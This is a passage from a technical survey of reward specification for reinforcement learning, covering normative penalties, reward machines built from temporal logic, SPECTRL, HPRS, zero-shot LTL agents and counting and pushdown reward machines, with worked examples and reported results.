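In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni proved that no LTL formula can both mean "*p* is obligatory" and be true of exactly the runs that comply. The negation of such a formula would mean "*p* is not obligatory", which is a permission. Every run complies with a permission, because permissions cannot be violated, so the negation would be true of every run. A run that complied with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

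The proof leaves the approach of Alechina and colleagues intact, because rewards only need a formula that picks out the runs to reward or penalise, not one that means "ought". But a single true-or-false formula is too coarse for contrary-to-duty rules. Neufeld and colleagues use a standard example: do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently. If the formula requires full compliance, nobody kills and the gentleness rule has no effect. If it accepts weak compliance, gentle killing is as good as not killing.

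One test case was a merchant that should keep out of dangerous areas but hand over its goods if bandits attack. The only route to market went through a dangerous area, so the formula for full compliance would have kept the merchant at home. The formula for weak compliance let it walk through a second dangerous area that it could have avoided.

Separate penalties restore the missing grades. In the 2024 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues gave a merchant a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. The merchant gave up its goods in the area it had to cross and went round the other one. Without the resetting automaton, it would have faced no further penalty after the first area and would have entered the second. The secondary rule carries the larger penalty, presumably because the merchant loses so much by giving up its goods. The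 penalty sizes reflect what it takes to change the agent's behaviour, not how serious each offence is.

The 2024 method handles exceptions by adding a reward that cancels the penalty. The merchant loses 100 for cutting wood from a tree but gains 100 if it had no wood at the time, and it cut wood exactly once, as intended. The penalty and the reward must stay equal in size. If somebody later halves the penalty but leaves the reward unchanged, the merchant gains a net 50 for an act that was only meant to be allowed.

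The alternative is to write the exception into the ban, so that the penalty applies only if the merchant already has wood. This is safer when there is one exception but tedious when there are many. The 2022 paper gives an algorithm that derives these formulas from a list of rules and exceptions by checking every combination of propositions. Ten propositions have 1,024 combinations and twenty have about a million, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

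### Larger games and the size of the penalty

The penalties in these experiments came from trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treated each rule as a separate objective, which made it possible to calculate penalties that enforce a given order of priority. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) reports that this calculation needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two rules in a fairly small environment.

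They also question strict priority itself. If a self-driving car must put avoiding collisions above everything else, and the garage is the only place where it can't collide with anything, its best policy is to stay parked. They therefore tried 100 penalty settings for each set of rules and chose the one with the best overall balance, allowing a slight loss on an important rule in return for a large gain on a less important one.

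The test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent normally earns 200 points for eating a frightened ghost. Different rules forbade this, permitted it for blue ghosts, required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and required it to stop for a turn after eating one. The table shows the averages for PPO, a standard learning algorithm that uses neural networks.

| Rules during training | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games with no ghost eaten in time | Score |
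|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | – | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts except blue ones | 0.02 | – | 963 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | 1.03 | 4% | 909 |
| The same, and stop for a turn after eating one | 1.10 | 3% | 1,030 |

The top row counts what the later rules would have forbidden. In the bottom two rows the rules conflict, and the agent had to eat one forbidden ghost to satisfy the more important rule, but it rarely ate a second. It broke the contrary-to-duty rule, by failing to stop, only about three times in a thousand games.

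The permission worked less well. The PPO agent ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 without any rules. Another algorithm, DQN, ate 1.90 and scored 1,214. The researchers think PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. A permission can therefore fail without any violations, so a designer who counts only violations will not notice. DQN did badly when the rules conflicted, missing the deadline in 41% of games.

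Under the plain ban on eating ghosts, larger penalties led to fewer violations and lower scores until both levelled off. The chosen penalty was 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth.

These agents received a list of useful facts, such as where the ghosts were. Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. Those agents learned the simple ban and the deadline separately, but training failed when the rules conflicted. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, while the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, long after the chances to eat one.

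## Combining clauses and setting weights

Writing down a set of conflicting rules, like those in the Pac-Man tests, is easier than training an agent to follow them. In the notation of Bacchus and colleagues, a designer only has to add another pair, consisting of a number and a formula, to the list.

Combining clauses is easy because the notation is compositional, which means that the meanings of the parts and the way they are joined determine the meaning of the whole. Anyone who knows which histories satisfy $\varphi$ and which satisfy $\psi$ also knows which satisfy "$\varphi$ and $\psi$".

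Researchers also use the word to claim that an agent can recombine skills it has already learned, or that an agent trained on some formulas can follow new ones. Neither claim follows from the definition, because both depend on the agent.

Knowing the best policy for each clause isn't enough to determine the best policy for their sum. When the bridge is the only clause, raising its value from 1 to 10 doesn't change the best policy. But in the earlier shortcut example, which also has a penalty of 1 for each step near a zombie, the same increase makes the agent switch from the safe path to the shortcut.

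### Running automata side by side

To turn a list of pairs $(r_1 : \varphi_1), \dots, (r_n : \varphi_n)$ into a single reward machine, Camacho and colleagues use a product construction:

1. Translate each formula $\varphi_k$ into its own finite automaton.
2. Take as the joint state the list of all the automata's current states, $(q_1, \dots, q_n)$.
3. After each step, give every automaton the same label $\sigma$ and let each one move by its own transition function $\delta_k$.
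4. Pay the sum of the numbers $r_k$ whose automata are now in an accepting state.

With $F_k$ for the accepting states of automaton $k$, the reward is

$$\rho(q, \sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\delta_k(q_k, \sigma) \in F_k\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one pair gives a reward of 1 for "*used_factory* and once *got_wood*" and another gives −0.2 for *near_zombie*. The first pair's automaton has three states (no wood yet, has had wood, just used the factory), and the second's has two (away, near).

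| Step | Label | Factory automaton | Zombie automaton | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *got_wood* | has had wood | away | 0 |
| 2 | *near_zombie* | has had wood | near | −0.2 |
| 3 | *used_factory*, *near_zombie* | just used the factory | near | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 4 | none | has had wood | away | 0 |

Camacho and colleagues prove that the joint machine always pays the same rewards as the original list. If the automata have $m_1, \dots, m_n$ states, the machine needs at most $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ states and $2^n$ different reward functions, one for each set of clauses that could be true together. Five clauses with four states each therefore give up to $4^5 = 1{,}024$ joint states and $2^5 = 32$ reward functions. (If every clause is worth 1, there are only six different totals, from 0 to 5.)

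The machine may be much smaller, because some combinations can never occur. The bridge machine for E1 has five states and an automaton for "once *got_wood*" has two, but only five of the ten pairs are reachable, because both automata change state on the same step when the agent gets wood. A program can also merge states that lead to the same future rewards. The machine in the table has six joint states but needs only two, to record whether the agent has had wood, because the current label determines everything else. Neither reduction helps with five unrelated errands that share no propositions, and all 1,024 states may be reachable.

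The size matters for learning because the faster algorithm of Camacho and colleagues keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each machine state, so it would need 1,024 estimates here. In their experiments, the agent had several tasks but worked on only one per run, so the machines could stay separate. The state counts of separate machines add instead of multiplying, so five machines with four states each need 20 estimates. The good results in those experiments are therefore not evidence that the algorithm works well with a large product.

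### "And" compared with a sum

A designer who wants both A and B can attach one number to the formula "A and B" or a number to each. (The table assumes that every reward is paid once.)

| The agent finishes | 1 for "A and B" | 1 for A, 1 for B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only A | 0 | 1 |
| only B | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 2 |

Suppose A is the bridge, B is a gem delivery, and the agent has time for only one. It does one of them if each has its own reward. But if only the conjunction is rewarded, the agent can't earn anything, so its best policy is to stand still if walking carries even a small penalty.

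The agent also takes different risks under the two versions. Suppose it can either build the bridge with certainty or try a risky plan that achieves both goals with probability $p$ and neither otherwise. Under the sum, the bridge is worth 1 and the plan $2p$, so the agent takes the risk only if $p$ is above 0.5. Under the conjunction, the bridge alone is worth nothing, so the agent takes the risk even at $p = 0.01$. Taking that risk is sensible if half the job is useless, as with fetching coffee and never delivering it, but a bridge is useful without gems.

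To reward an agent one time for finishing both A and B, the designer has to join clauses that stay true after each task is finished, as in "once A and once B", and then limit the reward for the whole formula to one time. Limiting each clause before joining them doesn't work, because "A is finished for the first time now" and "B is finished for the first time now" are both true only if the agent finishes A and B on the same step.

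Summing the clauses' rewards lets the agent trade one requirement for another. If building a bridge takes 40 steps and each gem delivery is worth 1, then without discounting, whether the agent builds the bridge depends on how many deliveries it would miss in that time.

| Length of run | Steps per delivery | Deliveries without the bridge | Deliveries with the bridge | The bridge must be worth more than |
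|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 90 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

If the bridge is worth 1, the agent never builds it in any of these cases. If a designer tunes the weight to 2.5 on runs of 100 steps, the agent will no longer build the bridge when the runs are shortened to 90 steps.

Attaching 1 to "a bridge and at least one delivery" prevents the trade, but gives the agent no reason to make a second delivery. It is better to reward each delivery only if the bridge already exists, using "*delivered* and once *made_bridge*". Ignoring the bridge then earns 0, while building it first earns 4 in the top row, 3 in the middle row and 6 in the bottom row. This condition does what the designer wanted the weight to do, and it still works when the run length changes, as long as there is time for a delivery after the bridge is built.

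### SPECTRL's four operators

SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) present in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, has no weights at all. The designer writes conditions on states and combines them with four operators:

| Expression | True of a run if |
|---|---|
| achieve *b* | *b* is true on some step |
| $\varphi$ ensuring *b* | the run satisfies $\varphi$ and *b* is true on every step |
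| $\varphi_1$ ; $\varphi_2$ | the run can be cut in two so that the first part satisfies $\varphi_1$ and the rest satisfies $\varphi_2$ |
| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | the run satisfies at least one of them |

In one example, a robot must reach *q* and then *p* while avoiding an obstacle and keeping some fuel. The safety constraint is written as part of the task it restricts, so a reader can see where it applies. In "(achieve *q* ensuring *safe*) ; achieve *p*", it applies only until the robot reaches *q*.

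The operators handle some of the four grid-world instructions better than others. E3 has to be attached to some task, because "ensuring" can't stand alone. E4 doesn't fit, because no operator repeats something an unknown number of times. E1 is possible, but there is no "and" between tasks, so the designer has to write out "wood, then iron" and "iron, then wood" as alternatives. Three tasks that can be done in any order need 6 alternatives, and five need 120. If the state records the contents of the bag, the designer can avoid listing the orders by writing "achieve (*has_wood* and *has_iron*)".

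SPECTRL gives the agent a score for how well a run satisfies each condition, not just a yes or no. Reaching a point scores 1 minus the distance to it, and avoiding an obstacle scores the distance from it. "Ensuring" and sequences take the lowest score among their parts, while "achieve" and "or" take the highest available. A robot that scores 0.6 for reaching *q*, 0.3 for reaching *p*, 0.5 for its closest approach to the obstacle and 2 for its remaining fuel gets 0.3 overall. Extra fuel can't make up for a collision, because a collision brings the minimum down to 0 and a run counts as successful only above 0.

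The scores still depend on an implicit choice of scale. If 2 litres is 4% of a tank and the designer measures fuel in tanks, the fuel score becomes 0.04 and the overall score drops from 0.3 to 0.04. The agent now raises its overall score by saving fuel instead of aiming more precisely at *p*. Changing the scale doesn't affect which runs succeed, but it changes which successful run scores highest.

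Scale also matters in random environments. Jothimurugan and colleagues want the policy that is most likely to satisfy the specification, but the agent maximises an average score. A policy that always succeeds with a score of 0.1 has a lower average than one that succeeds with 0.9 on nine runs in ten and fails with −1 on the tenth, which averages 0.71. They prove that their reward shaping preserves the best policy in environments without randomness, and rely on experiments for random ones. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) keeps the four operators and the aim of maximising the probability of success.

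The shaping gives partial credit for approaching the next stage of the task, plus a bonus for each completed stage. The bonus is large enough that a run stuck at a later stage never scores below one stuck at an earlier one. Designers who write subgoal rewards by hand have to ensure this themselves and also stop the agent from collecting the same reward twice.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on seven navigation tasks, with one to five goals in sequence, and on a task that required moving a cart while balancing a pole. They report success rates of at least 97% on every task. For the sequences of four and five goals, though, only four of five training runs came close to 100%, and the published curves omit the best and worst run for each task. Without the shaping, the agent learned only if it reached the end of a task by luck.

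A comparison agent trained directly on Li and colleagues' temporal-logic score did about as well on three of the shorter tasks, at least in some runs, but poorly on the three longest. Its policy had no memory of which goals it had visited, so the gap on long tasks mostly shows the value of memory rather than of the four operators.

### A fixed order of priorities

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) introduces HPRS, which sorts requirements into three classes with a fixed order of priority: safety, then a single target, then comfort. In the paper's driving example, the car must never hit a wall (safety) and must complete a lap (target). The five comfort requirements are staying near the centre of the track, keeping above a minimum speed, keeping below a maximum speed, using small steering angles and controlling the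 car smoothly.

Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. Safety scores are all or nothing, while the others can be partial. The method then multiplies each score by the scores of everything more important. For the car, with $S$ for safety, $T$ for lap progress and $C_1, \dots, C_5$ for comfort, this gives the potential

$$\Psi = S + S\,T + S\,T\,(C_1 + \dots + C_5).$$

| Situation | $S$ | $T$ | Sum of comfort scores | $\Psi$ |
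|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, smooth | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Halfway, jerky | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Near the finish, jerky | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Crashed near the finish | 0 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 |

The multiplication works like the condition on gem deliveries, so comfort adds nothing after a crash and little at the start of a lap. After each step, the agent receives the change in $\Psi$ plus a base reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise.

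Berducci and colleagues prove that adding these changes does not alter the optimal policy under the base reward. Over an undiscounted run, the changes add up to the last potential minus the first, so a car that starts jerking halfway round loses a point and gets it back when it drives smoothly again. Rewarding comfort can therefore help training reach a better policy, but comfort in the middle of the lap has no effect on which policy is optimal.

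Safety has a similar problem. The proof requires the potential to be the same at the end of every run, since any difference would remain in the total. Under that condition, the best policy is whichever reaches the target most often. Suppose a reckless car finishes 60% of its laps and crashes on the rest, while a careful one finishes 50% and never crashes. The base reward gives the reckless car 0.6 and the careful one 0.5. The researchers' measure of success gives 1 for safety, ½ for the target and up to ¼ for comfort. Leaving comfort aside, the reckless car gets $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$ and the careful one $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$. So the order of priorities shapes the learning signal, but the optimal policy isn't guaranteed to follow it. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), moves safety from the reward to a separate constraint and keeps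 the potential for the target and comfort.

The main experiments are in *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025). They cover eight simulated tasks:

- balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, both with an added obstacle
- two versions of a two-legged walker
- driving alone and behind another car
- a four-legged robot and a humanoid, each walking to a goal.

The researchers trained ten agents per task with each reward and tested each agent on 50 runs. The comparison included the experts' rewards supplied with the environments, two rewards computed from temporal-logic scores, and two weighted sums, one with equal weights and one that halved the weight from each class to the next.

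Agents learned faster with HPRS than with the alternatives, and HPRS matched or beat the experts' rewards on every task. The logic-based rewards produced agents that either rushed unsafely towards the target or were too cautious to reach it, because one dominant requirement could mask the others. The weighted sums were competitive on some tasks but did badly on harder ones such as the two-legged walker. That result is evidence against those two sets of weights, but a designer who tuned the weights for each task might do better.

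When the researchers removed the comfort requirements and retrained, comfort got worse on every task. This fits the cancellation above, since training stops well before it finds a perfect policy and the path it takes affects the result. They also ran the driving policies on real one-tenth-scale cars. Each task had at most seven requirements, whereas, according to the paper, over 200 rules are relevant to autonomous driving.

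A fixed order of classes also leaves some decisions to the designer. Every comfort requirement counts equally, so splitting one in two doubles its influence. The driving example does this with speed, listing the minimum and the maximum separately. The designer also sets the largest comfortable steering angle and decides whether keeping a distance from the car ahead counts as safety or comfort.

With a compositional syntax, someone still has to choose the weights, either directly in the list of pairs or indirectly through units, thresholds and classes. Weights in the list are easy to find and question, and a designer can set them by comparing whole runs, as Shi and Knox propose.

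### Recombining skills and following new formulas

Composition has a clearer payoff in learning. *Skill Machines* describes an agent that first learns one skill for each proposition, such as picking up something blue or picking up a square. For every possible outcome, a skill estimates the return from pursuing it. The agent combines skills by taking the lower estimate for "and" and the higher one for "or". Suppose a blue circle is close by and a blue square is further away:

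| Outcome | "Blue" skill | "Square" skill | "Blue and square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the blue circle | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| pick up the blue square | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The combined skill goes to the blue square without further training. For a task with several stages, the agent plans a route through the reward machine and builds a combined skill for each stage.

In a grid-world office, the agent trained its 11 skills once, for 100,000 steps, and reused them for every task. The hardest task was to deliver mail until none was left, deliver coffee as long as people were in the office, and then patrol four rooms, all without breaking a decoration. Ordinary Q-learning failed at this after 400,000 steps, while the recombined skills were close to optimal from the start. In an image-based game of collecting coloured shapes, the recombined skills sometimes failed at tasks such as "pick up blue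 objects or squares, but never blue squares", because small errors in the separate skills added up.

The paper proves that the agent will complete the task if the environment has no randomness and the agent can bring about every combination of propositions in the machine from any state. A door that locks behind the agent violates the second condition. Each skill is optimal only for its own stage, so the agent may take a short route to the wood that leaves it far from the factory.

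More recent systems train one neural network to follow formulas that were not in its training data. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which pursues the next subgoal and ignores later ones. The formulas used to test it include nested ones such as "avoid *a* until *b*, then avoid *c* until *d*, then avoid *e* until *f*". In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) observe that existing agents struggle when several propositions can be true at once, and they test a remedy in an environment based on chess.

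In a February 2026 paper with the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues developed that remedy into a system called StructLTL. It translates a formula into an automaton and lists the routes through it that satisfy the formula. Each stage of a route becomes two short logical conditions, one to make true and one to avoid. For example, with four propositions *a* to *d*, a transition may be possible under the labels {*a*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *d*} and {*a*, *b*, *d*}. Earlier systems gave the network such a list, while StructLTL gives it "*a* and not *c*". The network also receives the later stages, so it can avoid a convenient first step that makes the next one impossible.

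The tests used two simulated worlds. In one, a robot moves between coloured zones, and all the green zones disappear once it enters a purple one. In the other, it carries crates and vases around a warehouse. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates in each group of tasks, including those of two older systems, LTL2Action and DeepLTL.

| Tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
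|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones, five simpler tasks | 0.18–0.91 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Zones, three tasks that need planning ahead | 0.28–0.35 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.49–0.65 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Warehouse, ten tasks | 0.06–0.98 | 0.52–0.99 | 0.06–0.99 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Warehouse, six tasks with three conditions at once | – | 0.04–0.78 | 0.45–0.77 | 0.77–0.97 |

The bottom row is the most direct test of generalisation, because the agents had trained on at most two conditions at once. StructLTL's weakest result there is 0.77, with a wide 95% interval from about 0.56 to 0.93. On one of the ten ordinary warehouse tasks, StructLTL scored 0.80 and GenZ-LTL scored 0.93. GenZ-LTL also finished the zone tasks in fewer steps, helped by a handmade simplification of what the robot observes. The warehouse doesn't allow that simplification, so the researchers used a plainer version of GenZ-LTL there.

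StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two stages and still did better than the other systems on sequences of up to twelve, although longer ones were harder. Even with a success rate of 0.97, the agent fails three times in a hundred on a formula it was given in full, so a precise formula doesn't guarantee that the agent will satisfy it.

Each of these tasks is a single formula, which the agent either satisfies or doesn't. The results are therefore little evidence of how an agent would handle four instructions of different value, such as E1 to E4. Training requires numerical rewards even for a single formula. Jackermeier and colleagues give 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for a violation, to approximate the aim of satisfying the formula as often as possible. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$ if it tries and otherwise commits a violation. Ignoring discounting, trying earns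 $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average and standing still earns 0. With a 40% chance of success, the agent does better by standing still, though it then never satisfies the formula. If the reward for a violation were −0.1 instead, the agent would do better by trying whenever its chance of success was above about 9%.

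## Using several languages together

The agents in those tests followed formulas in a single logic, LTL. Camacho and colleagues doubt that one language suits every kind of reward. They write E1, E2 and E3 in LTL but give no formula for E4, the gem loop, which reads more like a computer program. They propose that designers write each clause in whichever language suits it, then translate all the clauses into reward machines.

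### One target for many languages

Researchers in robot planning and in hardware and software verification have developed many specification languages because no single one suits every property. Camacho and colleagues expect that no single language will suit every reward either.

Algorithms that use the structure of a reward can learn much faster than algorithms that receive only its numerical values, but researchers had designed them for particular languages. In 2018, some of the same researchers had produced one algorithm for rewards written in a part of LTL and another for reward machines. Supporting three learning methods in eight languages this way would take 24 implementations. If every language is translated into reward machines, eight translators and three learning implementations are enough. Compilers save work in the same way, by translating many programming languages into one intermediate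 form.

The earlier paper *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to planning programs, which are given the rules of the environment in advance. It translated formulas into finite automata and built the automata into the planning problem, so that existing planners could solve it without modification. Each step of the original problem becomes three: the agent acts, the automata update, and the reward arrives. To keep the discount per original step the same, the method replaces the discount factor with its cube root, so 0.9 becomes about 0.965. The method accepts any language that can be translated into finite automata.

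Languages translated into a common target also share improvements to it. In 2019, Camacho and colleagues added a form of reward shaping computed from the reward machine alone, so it works for any language that can be translated into one. It sped up learning in two of their three test games. But they took their reward machines from earlier work, so the results don't show how well a mixture of languages works in practice.

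### What each language offers

The table lists the languages that Camacho and colleagues consider. The last column gives the worst-case size of the finite automaton relative to the size of the formula, and a dash means they give no bound.

| Language | What it states easily | Expressive power | Size of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and co-safe LTL | bans, and goals to reach once | only bans and one-off goals | doubly exponential |
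| LTLf | order of events, plans with an end | less than finite automata | doubly exponential |
| PLTL | responses to earlier requests, permissions | same as LTLf | exponential |
| LDLf | repeated procedures mixed with temporal conditions | same as finite automata | doubly exponential |
| LTL with regular expressions (LTL-RE) | the same, in friendlier syntax | same as LDLf | – |
| Regular expressions | sequences and repetition | same as finite automata | exponential |
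| Part of Golog | if-then-else, while loops, free choice of actions | at most finite automata | – |
| Part of TLA+ | states, actions and how a step changes the state | at most finite automata | – |

(The PLTL entry is the tighter bound from De Giacomo and colleagues. The entry for regular expressions is a standard result.)

LDLf and regular expressions can each express everything else in the table, so a designer who knows either one would add a second language only for convenience. For example, ordinary regular expressions have no "and" operator, so a designer has to list both orders of E1, as in SPECTRL.

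Finite automata can express some ordinary instructions that LTLf cannot. Suppose a robot runs laps and should receive a reward on every second one. A finite automaton needs two states for this, "odd" and "even", and switches between them on each lap, but no LTLf formula describes the same histories.

The proof is short. Consider runs in which every step completes a lap, so that they differ only in length. For any LTLf formula, there is a length beyond which the formula is either true of all such runs or false of all of them. In other words, its truth value settles:

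- The proposition *lap* is true of every run.
- "Not" and "and" combine values that have settled, so the result settles too.
- "Next $\varphi$" is true of a run if $\varphi$ is true of the run that is one lap shorter, so it settles one lap later than $\varphi$.
- "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" is true if $\psi$ is true now, or if $\varphi$ is true now and the whole formula is true of the run that is one lap shorter. Once $\varphi$ and $\psi$ have settled, the formula is always true, always false, or the same as for the shorter run.

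All the other operators are combinations of these. But whether the number of laps is even changes with every lap and never settles. PLTL has the same power as LTLf, so it can't express this reward either. A regular expression can:

$$\big((\neg\textit{lap})^{*}\;\textit{lap}\;(\neg\textit{lap})^{*}\;\textit{lap}\big)^{+}$$

Each item describes one step. A star means that the item occurs zero or more times, and a plus means one or more times. A designer who prefers LTLf could add a proposition *even_lap* to the labelling function, but then code outside the formula would do the counting.

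### The gem loop as a program

In the style of Golog, a language for programming agents, E4 might look like this:

```
while gems_on_ground:
    while gems_on_ground and not bag_full:
        pick up a gem
    if bag_full:
        deliver the gems to the shed
        fetch an empty bag
```

Writing the instruction this way shows that the English version omits the last, partly filled bag. If there are ten gems and a bag holds four, the agent makes two deliveries and finishes with two gems in its bag. A designer who wants those gems in the shed has to add a line after the loop.

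The program describes how to behave but doesn't state when to pay. Suppose the agent should earn 1 for each delivery of a full bag. With *new_bag* for the event of fetching an empty bag, a regular expression for the histories that earn this reward is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{load} \;&=\; (\neg\textit{bag\_full})^{*}\;\;\textit{bag\_full}^{+}\;\;\textit{delivered}\\
\textit{rewarded} \;&=\; \big(\textit{load}\;\;(\neg\textit{new\_bag})^{*}\;\;\textit{new\_bag}\big)^{*}\;\;\textit{load}
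\end{aligned}
$$

The outer star represents the loop. The corresponding machine has three states (filling the bag, bag full, and needs a new bag), however many rounds the agent completes.

To add the zombie ban to the regular expression, the designer would have to insert "and no zombie is near" into all five items. Writing the ban separately in temporal logic, as "always not *near_zombie*", and requiring both it and the regular expression is easier. The ban's automaton has two states, kept and broken, and runs alongside the regular expression's automaton, just as automata for clauses in a single language do. The table omits steps on which nothing relevant happens.

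| Step | Label | Gem loop | Ban | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *bag_full* | bag full | kept | 0 |
| 2 | *delivered* | needs a new bag | kept | 1 |
| 3 | *new_bag* | filling | kept | 0 |
| 4 | *bag_full*, *near_zombie* | bag full | broken | 0 |
| 5 | *delivered* | needs a new bag | broken | 0 |

The joint machine has six states. The ban is broken in three of them, and none of those three can lead to a reward, so they can be merged into one, which leaves four states.

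E4 doesn't strictly need a second language, though. If a full bag stays full until the agent empties it, a PLTL formula can reward the same deliveries. Write *full_delivery* for "*delivered*, and previously *bag_full*". The formula is then

$$\textit{full\_delivery} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{previously}\,\big(\neg\,\textit{new\_bag}\ \text{since}\ \textit{full\_delivery}\big).$$

The agent is delivering a full bag now, and if it has done so before, it has fetched an empty bag since then. All four instructions can therefore be written in PLTL, so they are weaker evidence for mixing languages than they first seem. The regular expression shows the order of events in a round more directly, while the PLTL formula makes it easier to see what earns the reward.

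### Counting without a limit

No finite automaton can check that an agent delivers exactly as many gems as it has collected if there is no limit on the number. An automaton with $n$ states must be in the same state after the agent collects two different numbers of gems between 0 and $n$, say 3 and 5. If the agent then delivers three gems, the automaton either accepts in both cases or rejects in both, although three is correct only if the agent collected three.

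In practice, every training run has a maximum length. An agent that collects or delivers one gem per step can collect and deliver at most 100 gems in 200 steps, and a reward machine with a few hundred states can keep track of them. The problem is therefore writing and checking such a machine, and several recent designs shorten the machine by adding memory.

| Design | Memory besides the machine's states | Example |
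|---|---|---|
| Counting reward automaton | counters | deliver as many gems as the agent collected |
| Pushdown reward machine | a stack | return by the same path |
| RML reward machine | stored values, such as numbers or names | move south as far as the agent moved north |

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) lets each transition raise or lower a counter by a fixed amount. The automaton can test whether a counter is zero but cannot compare it with another number. In one example, an agent must visit the letter A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it visited A. With two visits to A, the automaton runs as follows.

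| Symbol | Stage | Counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | counting up | 1 | 0 |
| A | counting up | 2 | 0 |
| B | counting down | 2 | 0 |
| C | counting down | 1 | 0 |
| C | finished | 0 | 1 |

In a harder example, an agent in an office collects an unknown number of letters, makes one coffee for each, and delivers everything. The counting automaton has three working states and two counters, however many letters there are. An ordinary reward machine needs a state for every combination of stage and counts, and the researchers had to write a program to generate the machine.

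Counters shorten the specification but don't shrink the learning problem, because the policy has to take the counter values into account. On a grid of 100 squares, a machine with three states gives 300 combinations of square and state. Adding two counters that can each take 200 values gives $300 \times 200^2 = 12$ million combinations. Bester and colleagues reduce the experience needed for learning by updating the agent's estimates for every possible counter value after each step. Their agents learned a letter-counting task from fewer steps than agents with ordinary reward machines. However, the comparison used a separate reward machine and policy for each number of letters, so part of the gain may come from sharing experience across numbers.

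*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead, a list in which the machine can read and remove only the top item. The main example is a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and return by the same path. On the way out, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the one on top, which the machine then removes.

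| Move | Stack after the move, top first |
|---|---|
| up | up |
| up | up, up |
| right, finds the treasure | right, up, up |
| left | up, up |
| down | up |
| down, reaches the exit | empty |

If the policy's input includes the whole stack, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks for paths of up to ten moves. But the best move on the way back depends only on the top item, so the policy needs to distinguish only five cases, the four directions and an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 mazes. The agent given only the top item learned all three, while the agent given the whole stack learned only the 5×5 maze.

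One version of the counting automaton also learned the smallest maze, and another learned none. These failures were partly due to slow arithmetic. The automaton had to store the path as one large number, built up by repeated addition, and the researchers ended each episode after a fixed amount of real time.

An agent sometimes needs to see more than the top item of the stack. In a delivery task with several shops of each type, the best clothes shop to visit may depend on what the agent has to deliver next, which is the second item on the stack. Agents trained on eight deliveries, with a method that splits the task into subtasks, learned faster when they could see two items than when they could see one. The researchers give a test for whether limiting the view of the stack loses anything, but it requires first solving the full problem with a cap on the stack's size. The test is therefore more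 useful for analysing small examples than for avoiding the work on large ones.

In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) use RML, a language that engineers developed for checking software while it runs. RML events can carry values, as in "move north by 3", so a specification can store the 3 and later require a move south by the same distance. In one experiment, a letter displayed a number from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to visit B, C and finally D that many times. The RML agent learned the task for all ten numbers. Counting automata failed above 3, but only because the researchers had not defined events for them beyond that number. For the smaller numbers, the faster of the two counting methods learned more quickly than the RML agent.

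RML can express every reward that an ordinary reward machine can, and more. Its exact expressive power is still an open question. Stored values can grow without limit, so the number of memory states may be infinite. If it is, the usual guarantee that simple learning algorithms converge no longer applies. Donnelly and colleagues kept the number of states finite in their experiments.

More powerful machines are also harder to check. A program can decide whether two finite reward machines give the same rewards on every history, which is useful after someone simplifies a specification. A machine with two counters can do anything a computer program can, so no general method can decide even whether it will ever give a reward.

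Clauses also combine less freely. The maze task can be combined with the zombie ban because a finite automaton and a pushdown machine running side by side need only one stack. Two pushdown machines may need two stacks, and two stacks again give the full power of a computer program.

### What the formalisms can rank

Some objectives cause trouble for a different reason: memory doesn't help, or doesn't help enough. Abel and colleagues found tasks without a Markovian reward among rankings of policies and rankings of runs, as well as among sets of acceptable policies. Subramani and colleagues also build on work by Skalse and Abate (2023), who found such cases among these kinds of task:

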